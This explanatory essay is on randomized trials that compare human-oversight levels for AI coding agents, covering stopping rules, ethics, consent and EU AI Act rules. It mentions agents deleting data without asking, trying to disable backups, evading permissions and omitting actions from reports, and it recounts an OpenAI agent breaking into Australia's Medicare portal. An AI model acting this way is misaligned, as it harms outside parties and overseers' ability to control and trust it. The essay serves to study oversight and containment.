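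Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, show how this happens in a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 patients in each arm, one treatment had 45 successes and the other had 29, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). With one patient fewer in each arm, the difference was not significant. By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes but among many more patients, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

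Stopping boundaries correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the chance of a false alarm across all looks at 5%. With five evenly spaced looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with an extremely strict threshold and loosens it to about 0.04 by the last look. Error-spending functions specify how much of the 5% to use as information accumulates, so researchers can change the dates of the looks.

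Early stopping can also reduce the average number of participants a trial uses. In one set of simulations in *Interim Monitoring in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (Wu, Wang and Wahed, 2021), a SMART without interim looks needed 225 participants. With one look halfway and Pocock's boundary, it needed up to 252 but used 198 on average. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the maximum was 228 and the average was 203.

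### Deployments that have not reached the second stage

An interim look at a SMART includes units at different stages. Suppose 560 deployments join the example trial evenly over 24 weeks. At the end of week 16, 373 have joined, 280 have reached their week-4 decision and 93 have finished. Two-thirds of the deployments have started, but the trial has much less than two-thirds of its information about complete rules, so stopping boundaries based on enrolment would be wrong.

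Wu, Wang and Wahed use only the participants who have finished, which in this example would discard most of the data. *Interim Monitoring of Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials Using Partial Information* (Manschot, Laber and Davidian, 2022) instead uses everyone's records to predict outcomes. For a deployment in its sixth week, a regression could predict the week-12 score from the team's history, the agent's early errors and its assigned levels. The method then uses data from finished deployments to correct the predictions, much as Sawarni and colleagues did for single tasks.

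Manschot and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated data for a 284-patient trial of pain management. At the interim look, 51.4% of the planned patients had enrolled, 46.8% had reached the second decision and 34.9% had finished. The results crossed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary only when the analysis included the partial records. Stopping then would have reduced enrollment from 284 patients to 146.

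Most of the reduction in enrollment in the other simulations came from predicting outcomes, not from including unfinished participants. In one scenario with Pocock's boundary, average enrollment fell from 1,017 to 760 when the analysis used predictions based on finished participants alone, and to 729 when it also used unfinished ones. A company that records good information about its teams before the trial could therefore get most of the benefit from a simpler analysis that leaves out unfinished participants.

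Disasters happen on particular dates, so researchers can also analyze the time until the first serious harm. For outcomes of this type, Wang, Cheng and Wahed (2025), in *Interim Analysis in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials for Survival Outcomes*, use weights that change as each participant moves through the trial. Adapted to deployments that start at level 3, the weights are:

| Status when the harm occurs | Weight for 3-up | Weight for 3-stay |
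|---|---|---|
| Before the week-4 decision | 2 | 2 |
| Failed and moved down | 2 | 2 |
| Passed and moved up | 4 | 0 |
| Passed and stayed | 0 | 4 |

A disaster in week 2 counts against both rules because they are identical until week 4, while a disaster at level 4 in week 6 counts only against 3-up. No deployment can reach level 4 in its first four weeks, so an early look that finds no difference between the rules is very little evidence that promotion is safe.

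### Less evidence to stop for harm

A safety boundary need not match an efficacy boundary, because researchers who wrongly suspend a level lose some data and can resume later, while leaving a dangerous level running may cause other people irreversible losses. Stopping early for benefit is less urgent and ends the collection of safety data. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline, warns that some adaptive trials provide less safety information. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* argues that harm justifies stopping more clearly than superiority does.

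Medical trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and two other treatments, schedules interim analyses at 25%, 50% and 75% of enrolment. The safety boundary is a difference of 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36 standard errors at the three analyses, while the efficacy boundary is 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36. Requiring less evidence of harm produces more false alarms. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the protocol for another trial that sets a lower bar for harm, notes that early estimates based on a few bleeding events may be unstable.

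The method of Wu, Wang and Wahed has stopping boundaries for efficacy only. They reason that SMARTs usually combine treatments that regulators have already approved as safe. No regulator has approved level 4 as safe, so this reasoning does not apply to agents.

Even the looser safety boundary would be far too slow for disasters. If two levels have equal numbers of deployments, it would take seven disasters at one level and none at the other to reach that boundary of 2.37 standard errors, by an exact calculation. Reaching the first efficacy boundary would take 18 disasters at one level and none at the other. Statistical boundaries suit harms that are common enough to compare, such as outages and reverted changes.

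According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, doctors can sometimes attribute a rare reaction, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, to a drug from a single case. A heart attack in an older patient might have happened anyway, so a committee has to compare the arms. Similarly, if logs show that a level-4 agent deleted a database without asking anyone, that one case is enough to act on, but a rise in security defects needs a comparison between arms.

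### A stopping plan for the example trial

The example trial needs three responses of increasing scope. *When enough is enough* describes a similar range in a trial of fluids for critically ill children, where the monitoring committee could recommend closing recruitment to a subgroup, stopping one arm or stopping the whole trial early.

| Response | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back one deployment | The agent attempts a disastrous action, evades a permission or leaves a consequential action out of its report | Software halts the agent at once; the team restores what it can and restarts the agent at level 1 after two days |
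| Suspend one level | One serious harm that the logs trace to that level, two similar near misses in unrelated teams, or a common harm that crosses the safety boundary | Nobody else enters the level; its deployments move to level 1 while investigators look for the cause |
| End the trial | Serious harm from a cause that all levels share, severe harm to outsiders that nobody can repair, or a failure of the logs that hides further harm | Every agent stops or moves to level 1 |

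Rollback has to be automatic because an agent can do more damage in the minutes before a person responds. A named investigator should be able to suspend a level the same day, without waiting for the next scheduled interim analysis. Deployments at a suspended level move to level 1 instead of down one level because level 2 may offer less protection than level 3. If a model that every deployment uses caused the harm, suspending one level would leave the others exposed, so the trial should end.

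The trial should not stop early just because one rule produces more work. Stopping would save little if most deployments had already started, and it would lose data from the later weeks about harm at level 4, which is the scarcest information.

The FDA says very short trials may need planned pauses before researchers raise a dose. The example trial can get the same protection by staggering its start. Suppose 100 deployments begin two weeks before the others, half of them at level 3. If 80% of those pass, about 20 will move up to level 4 and spend two weeks there before any other deployment reaches its week-4 decision. Even if none of the 20 has a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the rate of disasters in those two weeks is about 14%, so this precaution can detect only an extremely dangerous level.

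The rest of the plan has similar limits. With 80 deployments at level 4, the chance of suspending the level depends on its true rate of serious harm and on how many events the researchers wait for:

| True rate of serious harm | Suspended after one event | Suspended after two events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 19% |
| 1 in 50 | 80% | 48% |
| 1 in 20 | 98% | 91% |

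Suspending an autonomy level after the first serious harm is clearly better than waiting for more when the logs establish the cause. But a level that causes disaster in 1 of 1,000 deployments would usually finish the trial without being suspended.

### How stopping changes the estimate

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, because a lucky run of results is more likely to cross the stopping boundary. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of treatments that prevent events such as heart attacks. In typical trials that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the observed reduction. The median overestimate was 14.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for significant results when the same kind of trial ran to completion. Keeping the overestimate below 5 points took about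 250 events. That number depends on the researchers' assumptions about how well new drugs work, but no trial of rare disasters will record nearly that many events.

Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial that stopped when 174 patients had completed follow-up, with an odds ratio of 2.24 in favour of the treatment. The final odds ratio, from 221 patients, was 2.28. The similarity is only a weak check on the earlier estimate, because most of the patients were in both analyses.

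Stopping for harm exaggerates the harm in the same way. Suppose level 4 causes disaster in 1 of 1,000 deployments, and the researchers suspend it after the first event. If an event occurs in the trial's 80 deployments, the observed rate is at least 1 in 80, more than twelve times the true rate. If no event occurs, the observed rate is zero. The researchers should therefore report the rule that triggered the suspension and a confidence interval that accounts for it, rather than present the observed rate as the rate a company should expect.

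After a suspension, the researchers also cannot estimate the full 12-week outcome of 3-up for later deployments, because none of them can move to level 4. They can still compare the other three rules if the suspension affects only level 4. If they fix the problem and reopen the level, they should analyze the periods before and after the fix separately, because deployments after the fix receive a different version of level 4.

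Researchers should also keep monitoring deployments after stopping them. Ciolino and colleagues describe an Alzheimer's drug trial that ended early, with 557 of its 1,650 planned participants, because of signs of liver damage. Its researchers halted the drug immediately but followed the participants for another six months to look for lasting harm. A faulty permission or a leaked password can likewise cause damage long after an agent has returned to level 1.

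## Whether it is ethical to randomize oversight

A stopping plan limits the damage once a trial is running. Whether a company may start one is a separate question, because a coin flip would decide how closely people watch an agent that could harm others. The case for allowing it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organizations now set oversight levels without good evidence about which level works best.
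2. Informed people disagree about which of the compared levels is better.
3. Each compared level is already acceptable in practice.
4. Assigning levels by lot therefore adds no unjustified risk, and it produces knowledge that organizations would otherwise lack.

A vendor that changes the default for all its users at once exposes them all to an untested policy and has no comparison group to reveal a mistake. A randomized trial exposes fewer people and is more likely to find the mistake. This is a good answer to the complaint that a trial treats people as test subjects.

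The first premise is largely true for staged rules, since nobody seems to have published a test of when an agent should be promoted. It is weaker for dangerous commands, because Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of them than the company's paid testers did. A company that believes that result shouldn't leave a tired reviewer as the only safeguard at level 2. It could run the same automated check at both levels, as a backup to the reviewer, and randomize only the human approval.

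### Acceptable for each deployment

The third premise hides a gap, because a level can be acceptable in general and wrong for a particular deployment. Suppose 100 agents work on payment systems and 100 on internal tools, with these chances of serious harm:

| Work | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment systems | 1% | 4% |
| Internal tools | 1% | 1% |

Sensible managers would keep the payment agents at level 2 and let the others work at level 3, which would cause two serious harms on average. Assigning every agent's level by coin flip would cause 3.5. Random assignment adds 1.5 harms, even though both levels are in ordinary use, because it does not use what the managers know about the agents.

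The premise must therefore hold for every deployment that enters the trial. Before the first draw, someone responsible for the work should confirm that they would accept any level the deployment might reach. This requirement would exclude the payment agents, and the trial's results would not apply to them.

Managers may know less than this example assumes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained far more of the variation in granted autonomy than differences between kinds of work. If autonomy levels now depend mainly on who is in charge, assigning them at random loses little.

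Many developers bypass permission checks, but this is also poor evidence that the practice is acceptable. They may be unable to defend it to a customer whose data the agent deleted.

### Where real uncertainty ends

Equipoise is real uncertainty among informed people about which of the compared options is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that the expert community must be uncertain, but the individual doctor need not be. A doctor who favours one treatment can still enrol patients if equally competent colleagues favour the other. By the same standard, a manager who feels sure that level 3 is better can take part in an agent trial if informed colleagues disagree.

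Whether people can reasonably disagree about the need for review depends on the action. Suppose a review takes two minutes and always catches a mistake. If a mistaken routine edit takes 20 minutes to repair, reviewing edits saves time only when more than one in ten is wrong. People could reasonably disagree about whether an agent makes that many mistakes. If a mistaken deletion takes 1,000 hours to repair, review is worthwhile even if only one deletion in 30,000 is wrong. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate for Anthropic's testers, review still saves time when more than about one deletion in 4,000 is wrong. A four-week record cannot show that an agent is more reliable than that, so people cannot reasonably disagree about whether to check deletions.

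Equipoise can also end between the two draws. At the start, nobody has seen this agent work with this team. By week 4, the team has a record that may make the appropriate level of oversight clear for some deployments, which is why failing deployments move down without being randomized. An agent might also pass the written check with two errors in 50 audited actions, one of which was an attempt to switch off the backups. It would then be eligible for promotion, but hardly any informed person would promote it.

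Supervisors therefore need a veto on listed safety grounds, which they must use before the second draw. If they veto a fifth of the deployments that pass, the pooled comparison of moving up with staying would need about 730 deployments instead of about 580.

The opposite case is less worrying. A team whose agent had a perfect month may think another eight weeks of approvals would be pointless. If the team is right, staying at level 2 wastes time but doesn't endanger anyone. It is fair to assign that inconvenience at random to a team that has agreed to it, but it would not be fair to expose outsiders to danger that way.

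### Users, reviewers and employees

The developers who use an agent are in the best position to accept the risk because they benefit from its speed, know its level of autonomy and can stop it.

Reviewers have more to lose, because Level 2 gives them more requests to read and planted errors create a record of how many each person missed. A manager could use that record in a pay review, so the researchers should withhold individual catch rates from the employer and report only group results.

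Employees may also feel unable to refuse when their manager has volunteered the team. They could answer the researchers privately, and the company could promise that refusing will not affect their work. Even so, a developer who shares an agent with three others cannot individually opt out of its assigned autonomy level. That developer can refuse to let the researchers use their personal data or ask for other work, but the team's level will still affect the code they all maintain.

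### The Medicare breach and people outside the trial

Customers, the maintainers of public software libraries, and the owners of any computer the agent can reach are outside the trial. They don't get the saved hours, and nobody asks them to take part.

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website shows how wide this group can be. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal agent without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

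OpenAI later told the agency responsible for the portal that the model had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar assurance when he revealed the breach, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

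The breach is still the hard case for the argument above, although it was not part of an oversight trial and a coding agent with narrow permissions might never have reached the portal. The task was ordinary research, so a trial that excluded only dangerous-sounding tasks would have included it, which is why the limit has to apply to what the agent can access.

The delay in finding and reporting the breach is just as important. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The example trial lasts 84 days, so an agent that committed a similar breach on its first day could pass the week-4 check, move up a level and reach the end of the trial before the victim heard about it.

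The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. Senior government offices, including the Prime Minister's, learned of the breach nine days after the email. An agent trial should therefore have someone who contacts the affected organization directly and confirms that a person there has understood the warning.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament in October and described new internal measures. Apologies and compensation matter after an accident, but they can't replace consent.

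One defense of exposing strangers to a trial's risks without their consent is that people constantly impose small risks on one another, for example by driving. Companies also run agents outside trials without asking the strangers affected. This defense works only if the trial adds no appreciable risk for outsiders beyond what the company would otherwise impose. No trial of realistic size could show this for rare disasters, so the company has to rely on containment, such as blocking the agent's access to outside systems, rather than on a prediction that the agent will behave safely.

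### Randomizing doctors' hours and supervision

American hospitals have already randomized working conditions that could affect outsiders. The FIRST and iCOMPARE trials tested limits on shift lengths for residents (doctors in training). Programmes in the standard group kept the existing rules, which limited first-year residents to 16-hour shifts. Programmes in the flexible group could exceed the shift limits and shorten the rest between shifts, but both groups kept an average limit of 80 hours a week.

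Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) reported FIRST in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*. Silber and colleagues (2019) reported patient outcomes from iCOMPARE in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*.

| | FIRST | iCOMPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Units randomized | 117 surgical training programmes | 63 internal medicine programmes |
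| Trial year | 2014–15 | 2015–16 |
| Patient outcome | Death or serious complication | Death within 30 days |
| Flexible hours | 9.1% | 12.5%, from 12.6% the year before |
| Standard hours | 9.0% | 12.2%, from 12.7% the year before |

Both trials met their criteria for non-inferiority. In FIRST, residents with flexible hours were also less likely to leave during an operation (7.0% against 13.2%). The iCOMPARE result is less reassuring because mortality improved by about 0.4 percentage points less in the flexible group, and the upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.93 points, just inside the one-point margin. That margin allows for one extra death per 100 patients, a risk the patients had not agreed to.

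In November 2015, the advocacy group Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association complained to the federal office that oversees research on people. They argued that very long shifts exposed residents to car crashes and other injuries, and patients to mistakes, and that neither group had given informed consent. The ethics board at FIRST's lead university had decided that the trial was not research on human subjects, and iCOMPARE's board had waived consent.

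The dispute was about whether both options were already acceptable in practice. Supporters could reply that senior residents already worked the longer shifts, that first-year residents had done so until 2011, and that hospitals routinely change schedules without asking patients. But the accrediting body had to waive its own rules before the flexible programmes could use those shifts. A company whose policy forbids level 4 would face the same difficulty if it suspended that policy for a trial.

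The complaint about residents' consent also seems stronger than a comparison with ordinary scheduling suggests. A resident who disliked the assigned schedule could not easily move to another programme. The reassuring results do not resolve this complaint, because nobody knew them when the trials began.

A smaller experiment varied supervision itself. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*, Finn and colleagues (2018) randomized the order in which 22 senior doctors provided two kinds of supervision. Each doctor joined the residents' rounds for patients already in hospital during one period, and was available but did not join them during the other.

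In a trial comparing closer with standard supervision of medical residents, the medical error rate was 91.1 per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 with standard supervision, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). First-year residents spoke less when the senior doctor was present, and 72% felt they had enough autonomy under closer supervision, compared with 91% under standard supervision. Closer supervision may still be useful, because a 15% reduction in errors would be valuable and the study was too small to confirm or exclude it. The trial does show that informed people can reasonably be unsure whether more supervision is better, even where patients' safety is at stake. Residents also need autonomy to learn, a benefit that may have no equivalent for a coding agent.

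### Why people object to comparing acceptable policies

Many people dislike randomized trials even when they accept both options being compared. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. It could print the checklist on their badges, hang it on a poster, or randomly assign patients to doctors who use one or the other. Participants often rated the experiment as less appropriate than giving everyone either version without testing it. The pattern also appeared among relevant professionals and persisted when there was no reason to prefer either option.

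Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disputed this interpretation in *Critical Condition*, arguing that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. Average ratings can hide this. Suppose half of a group rates the badge 5 and the poster 2, while the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, it averages 2, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself.

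In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck and colleagues (2020) therefore asked the same people about both policies and the experiment. Some participants approved of both policies but still objected to the experiment. Both explanations probably apply to some people.

This research is a reason to explain the comparison in an agent trial carefully, not to abandon it. An employee who thinks managers already know the right level may change her mind after seeing how little evidence they have. But the participants in these studies judged short scenarios in which both options seemed harmless. An employee who objects to level 4 because the agent can delete her work is objecting to the level itself, and the company should not dismiss her objection as a prejudice against experiments.

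### What a company may keep secret

A recent experiment with software workers withheld more information. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a one-day trial by Stanford researchers at a large IT services firm based in India. The researchers randomized 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend. They assigned 849 to work without AI, 2,977 to a weaker set of AI models and 2,980 to a stronger set. Each person had two blocks of seven programming tasks.

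The firm removed all participants' existing access to AI tools without advance notice. Participants did not know the hypotheses or the structure of the groups, and each learned only their own condition at first login. They knew that bonuses existed, but not all the eligibility rules. They did not know that the second block would present its requirements in a different form.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because people who know they are in the disadvantaged group may try less hard or try to prove a point. Losing AI tools for a day is also a small and reversible loss for most people. The unannounced removal is harder to defend, since an employee with an urgent deadline could have planned around it with notice. The hidden bonus rules are questionable too, because participants could not know what would affect their reward. The public registration does not describe how employees agreed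 to take part, which matters because their employer registered them for the study.

Bennett and colleagues did protect one group by never assigning people without coding skills to work without AI, which they considered "unfair and demotivating". Instead, they set those employees' scores without AI to zero. For these 2,556 people, or 38% of the sample, the estimated effect of having AI at all therefore depends on an assumption instead of a random comparison. The assumption is plausible, but it was needed because an option was excluded for ethical reasons.

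Keeping the agent's level of autonomy secret would be more dangerous in a trial of oversight, because a reviewer who does not know the level cannot tell whether anyone else is checking the agent's actions. Everyone who works with the agent should know its current level, the possible later levels and how to stop it. The researchers can still tell reviewers that some approval requests will contain planted errors without saying which ones.

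### Giving better rules better odds

Even with consent, it can seem wrong to keep assigning half the deployments to a rule that is doing badly. Thompson sampling is a method that changes the odds as evidence accumulates, so that a rule's chance of assignment follows the current probability that it is the best. Norwood and colleagues adapt it to SMARTs. If ρⱼ is the estimated probability that rule j is best, its chance of assignment is

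rⱼ = ρⱼᶜ / Σ ρᵥᶜ,

where the sum covers all the rules and c is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how strongly the odds respond. For four invented values of ρ, the chances would be:

| Rule | Probability of being best | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-up | 70% | 25% | 49% | 70% |
| 3-stay | 20% | 25% | 26% | 20% |
| 2-stay | 8% | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| 3-up | 2% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

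An early run of luck can leave the method stuck on a worse rule, because the better rule then gets too few deployments to show that it is better. Norwood and colleagues describe three protections: starting with a period of fixed odds, using a small c, and setting a minimum probability for every option.

Unequal odds usually make a comparison less precise. A two-arm trial that needs 350 deployments with even odds needs about 547 if 80% go to one arm. If the favoured arm is the better one, about 109 deployments get the worse rule instead of 175, but the company must wait for almost 200 more deployments before it can apply the result elsewhere. If the researchers favour the wrong arm, 437 deployments get the worse rule.

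The loss of efficiency can be smaller when a trial compares many rules. In simulations based on real SMARTs, Norwood and colleagues found that Thompson sampling could improve participants' outcomes without making the final comparisons less efficient. This is plausible when the method moves participants from clearly bad rules to the leading ones.

In the example trial, slow outcomes limit the benefit of updating the odds. If 560 deployments join evenly over 24 weeks, 280 will have drawn a starting level before the first week-12 result arrives, but only about 187 will have reached the second draw at week 4. Updating the odds at the second draw would therefore help more deployments than updating them only at the first.

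A more serious problem is that Thompson sampling favors whichever rule scores best on the chosen outcome. If that outcome is useful work, and disasters are too rare to appear in the data, the method will assign more and more deployments to a fast but dangerous rule. The company could let the assignment odds move freely toward closer oversight and cap any movement toward looser oversight. It would also need to account for model updates, because when the odds change over time, a rule can look better only because it was used more often with a better model.

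*Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (Wang, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) describes another approach, which takes account of what participants want. The first stage assigns treatments with even odds. At the second stage, a simulated market with limited places for each treatment sets each person's odds, based on their preference and a prediction of which treatment would help them more.

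Suppose 60 agent deployments pass, 45 teams want to move up and 15 want to stay, and there are 30 places at each level. If a fair coin decides, 30 teams on average get the level they want. The researchers could instead give the 15 cautious teams a 90% chance of staying and the other 45 a 63% chance of moving up. About 42 teams would then get the level they want, and each level would still receive 30 deployments.

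Only one or two of the 15 cautious teams would move up. Each would need a large weight to represent all 15, so the trial would need about 50% more passing deployments for the same precision. The larger trial may be worthwhile if teams would otherwise refuse to join, as METR's developers did. But a team's enthusiasm for autonomy reflects the benefits to itself, not the effects on outsiders, so preferences should affect the odds only among levels that already protect outsiders.

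### What the EU AI Act allows

The European Union's AI Act sets specific requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems. A coding agent that edits a team's internal tools would usually not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would, because the act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes employment.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not require a person to approve every action, but the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

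The wording seems to allow more than one acceptable level, and therefore a random choice between them. Each level would have to satisfy the article on its own, since random assignment cannot excuse inadequate oversight. Levels 2 and 3 could qualify if the reviewers and auditors have the time and skill to intervene. Level 4 is doubtful because people must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, so a report afterwards would not be enough without live monitoring and a working stop control.

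A trial cannot randomize some kinds of oversight. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so a trial could not randomly reduce the number to one. The requirement has exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

Article 14 mainly governs how the provider designs the system, while the European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for the company that uses it. The company must follow the provider's instructions, so it could not test level 3 if those instructions require human approval. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the act, it must suspend use and inform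 the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

These duties do not apply yet. Article 14 will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. National Law Review explains that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.

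*Article 60* also requires providers that test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it to have a plan approved by the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. Most providers must also register the test, which may last up to six months and can be extended by another six. A 12-week trial would fit within that limit if enrolment were quick.

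*Article 61* requires informed consent, freely given in advance, from the subjects of a test, whom the act defines as the people who participate in it. The owner of a website that an agent attacks isn't a participant, so this rule would not have protected the Medicare portal. Complying with the act would therefore not be enough to make an agent trial ethical.

### Conditions for an acceptable trial

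The weaknesses in the argument suggest what a company should have in place before the first draw.

| Condition | In the example trial | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum oversight | At every level, the agent can reach only listed systems, software outside its control logs its actions, and a person can stop it | Outsiders cannot consent, and an agent at level 4 may not report its own mistakes |
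| Excluded actions | Deleting live data, moving money, changing permissions and contacting outside systems always need an automated check and human approval | Informed people do not disagree about checking these actions |
| Reversible steps | Teams test their backups first, and can undo any change that the agent makes freely | A later demotion cannot repair permanent damage |
| Disclosure | Teams learn the possible levels and the use of planted errors before they agree; customers learn about the trial if it touches their data or service | Employees and customers cannot object to something they do not know about |
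| Independent monitoring | A committee with no stake in the product sees the results by group and can suspend a level | The company and the vendor both benefit from looser oversight |
| Publication | The researchers register the full plan before the first draw and publish all results, including incidents | The promised knowledge is part of the justification for the risk |

If the agent only edits an internal tool, a general notice to customers seems sufficient, without asking each one for consent. If it can affect a customer's records, the customer should be able to refuse, because containment would be the only other protection. If neither refusal nor containment is possible, the company should leave that work out of the trial.

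The monitoring committee needs to see the logs as well as the outcome scores, and soon enough to find a breach within days. Its stopping boundaries should require less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit. The plan should also set a deadline for warning outsiders, such as 24 hours after the first credible sign of a breach.

Publication requires a trial large enough to answer its question. A company that can enrol only 60 deployments cannot justify the risk of level 4 by promising to learn whether promotion from level 3 is better than staying there. It could run a simpler comparison or use a simulated environment instead. Researchers can protect legitimate secrets by depositing the complete plan with a registry and releasing the hidden parts when the trial ends. They should report a suspended level as prominently as a successful one, since another company may be about to adopt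 the same rule.

These conditions make the compared levels safer than the ones many companies use now. Level 4 in particular lets an agent act freely only if its actions are reversible and stay inside a closed environment. If a company finds that promotion is beneficial under these protections, it could not use that result to justify the same promotion without them.
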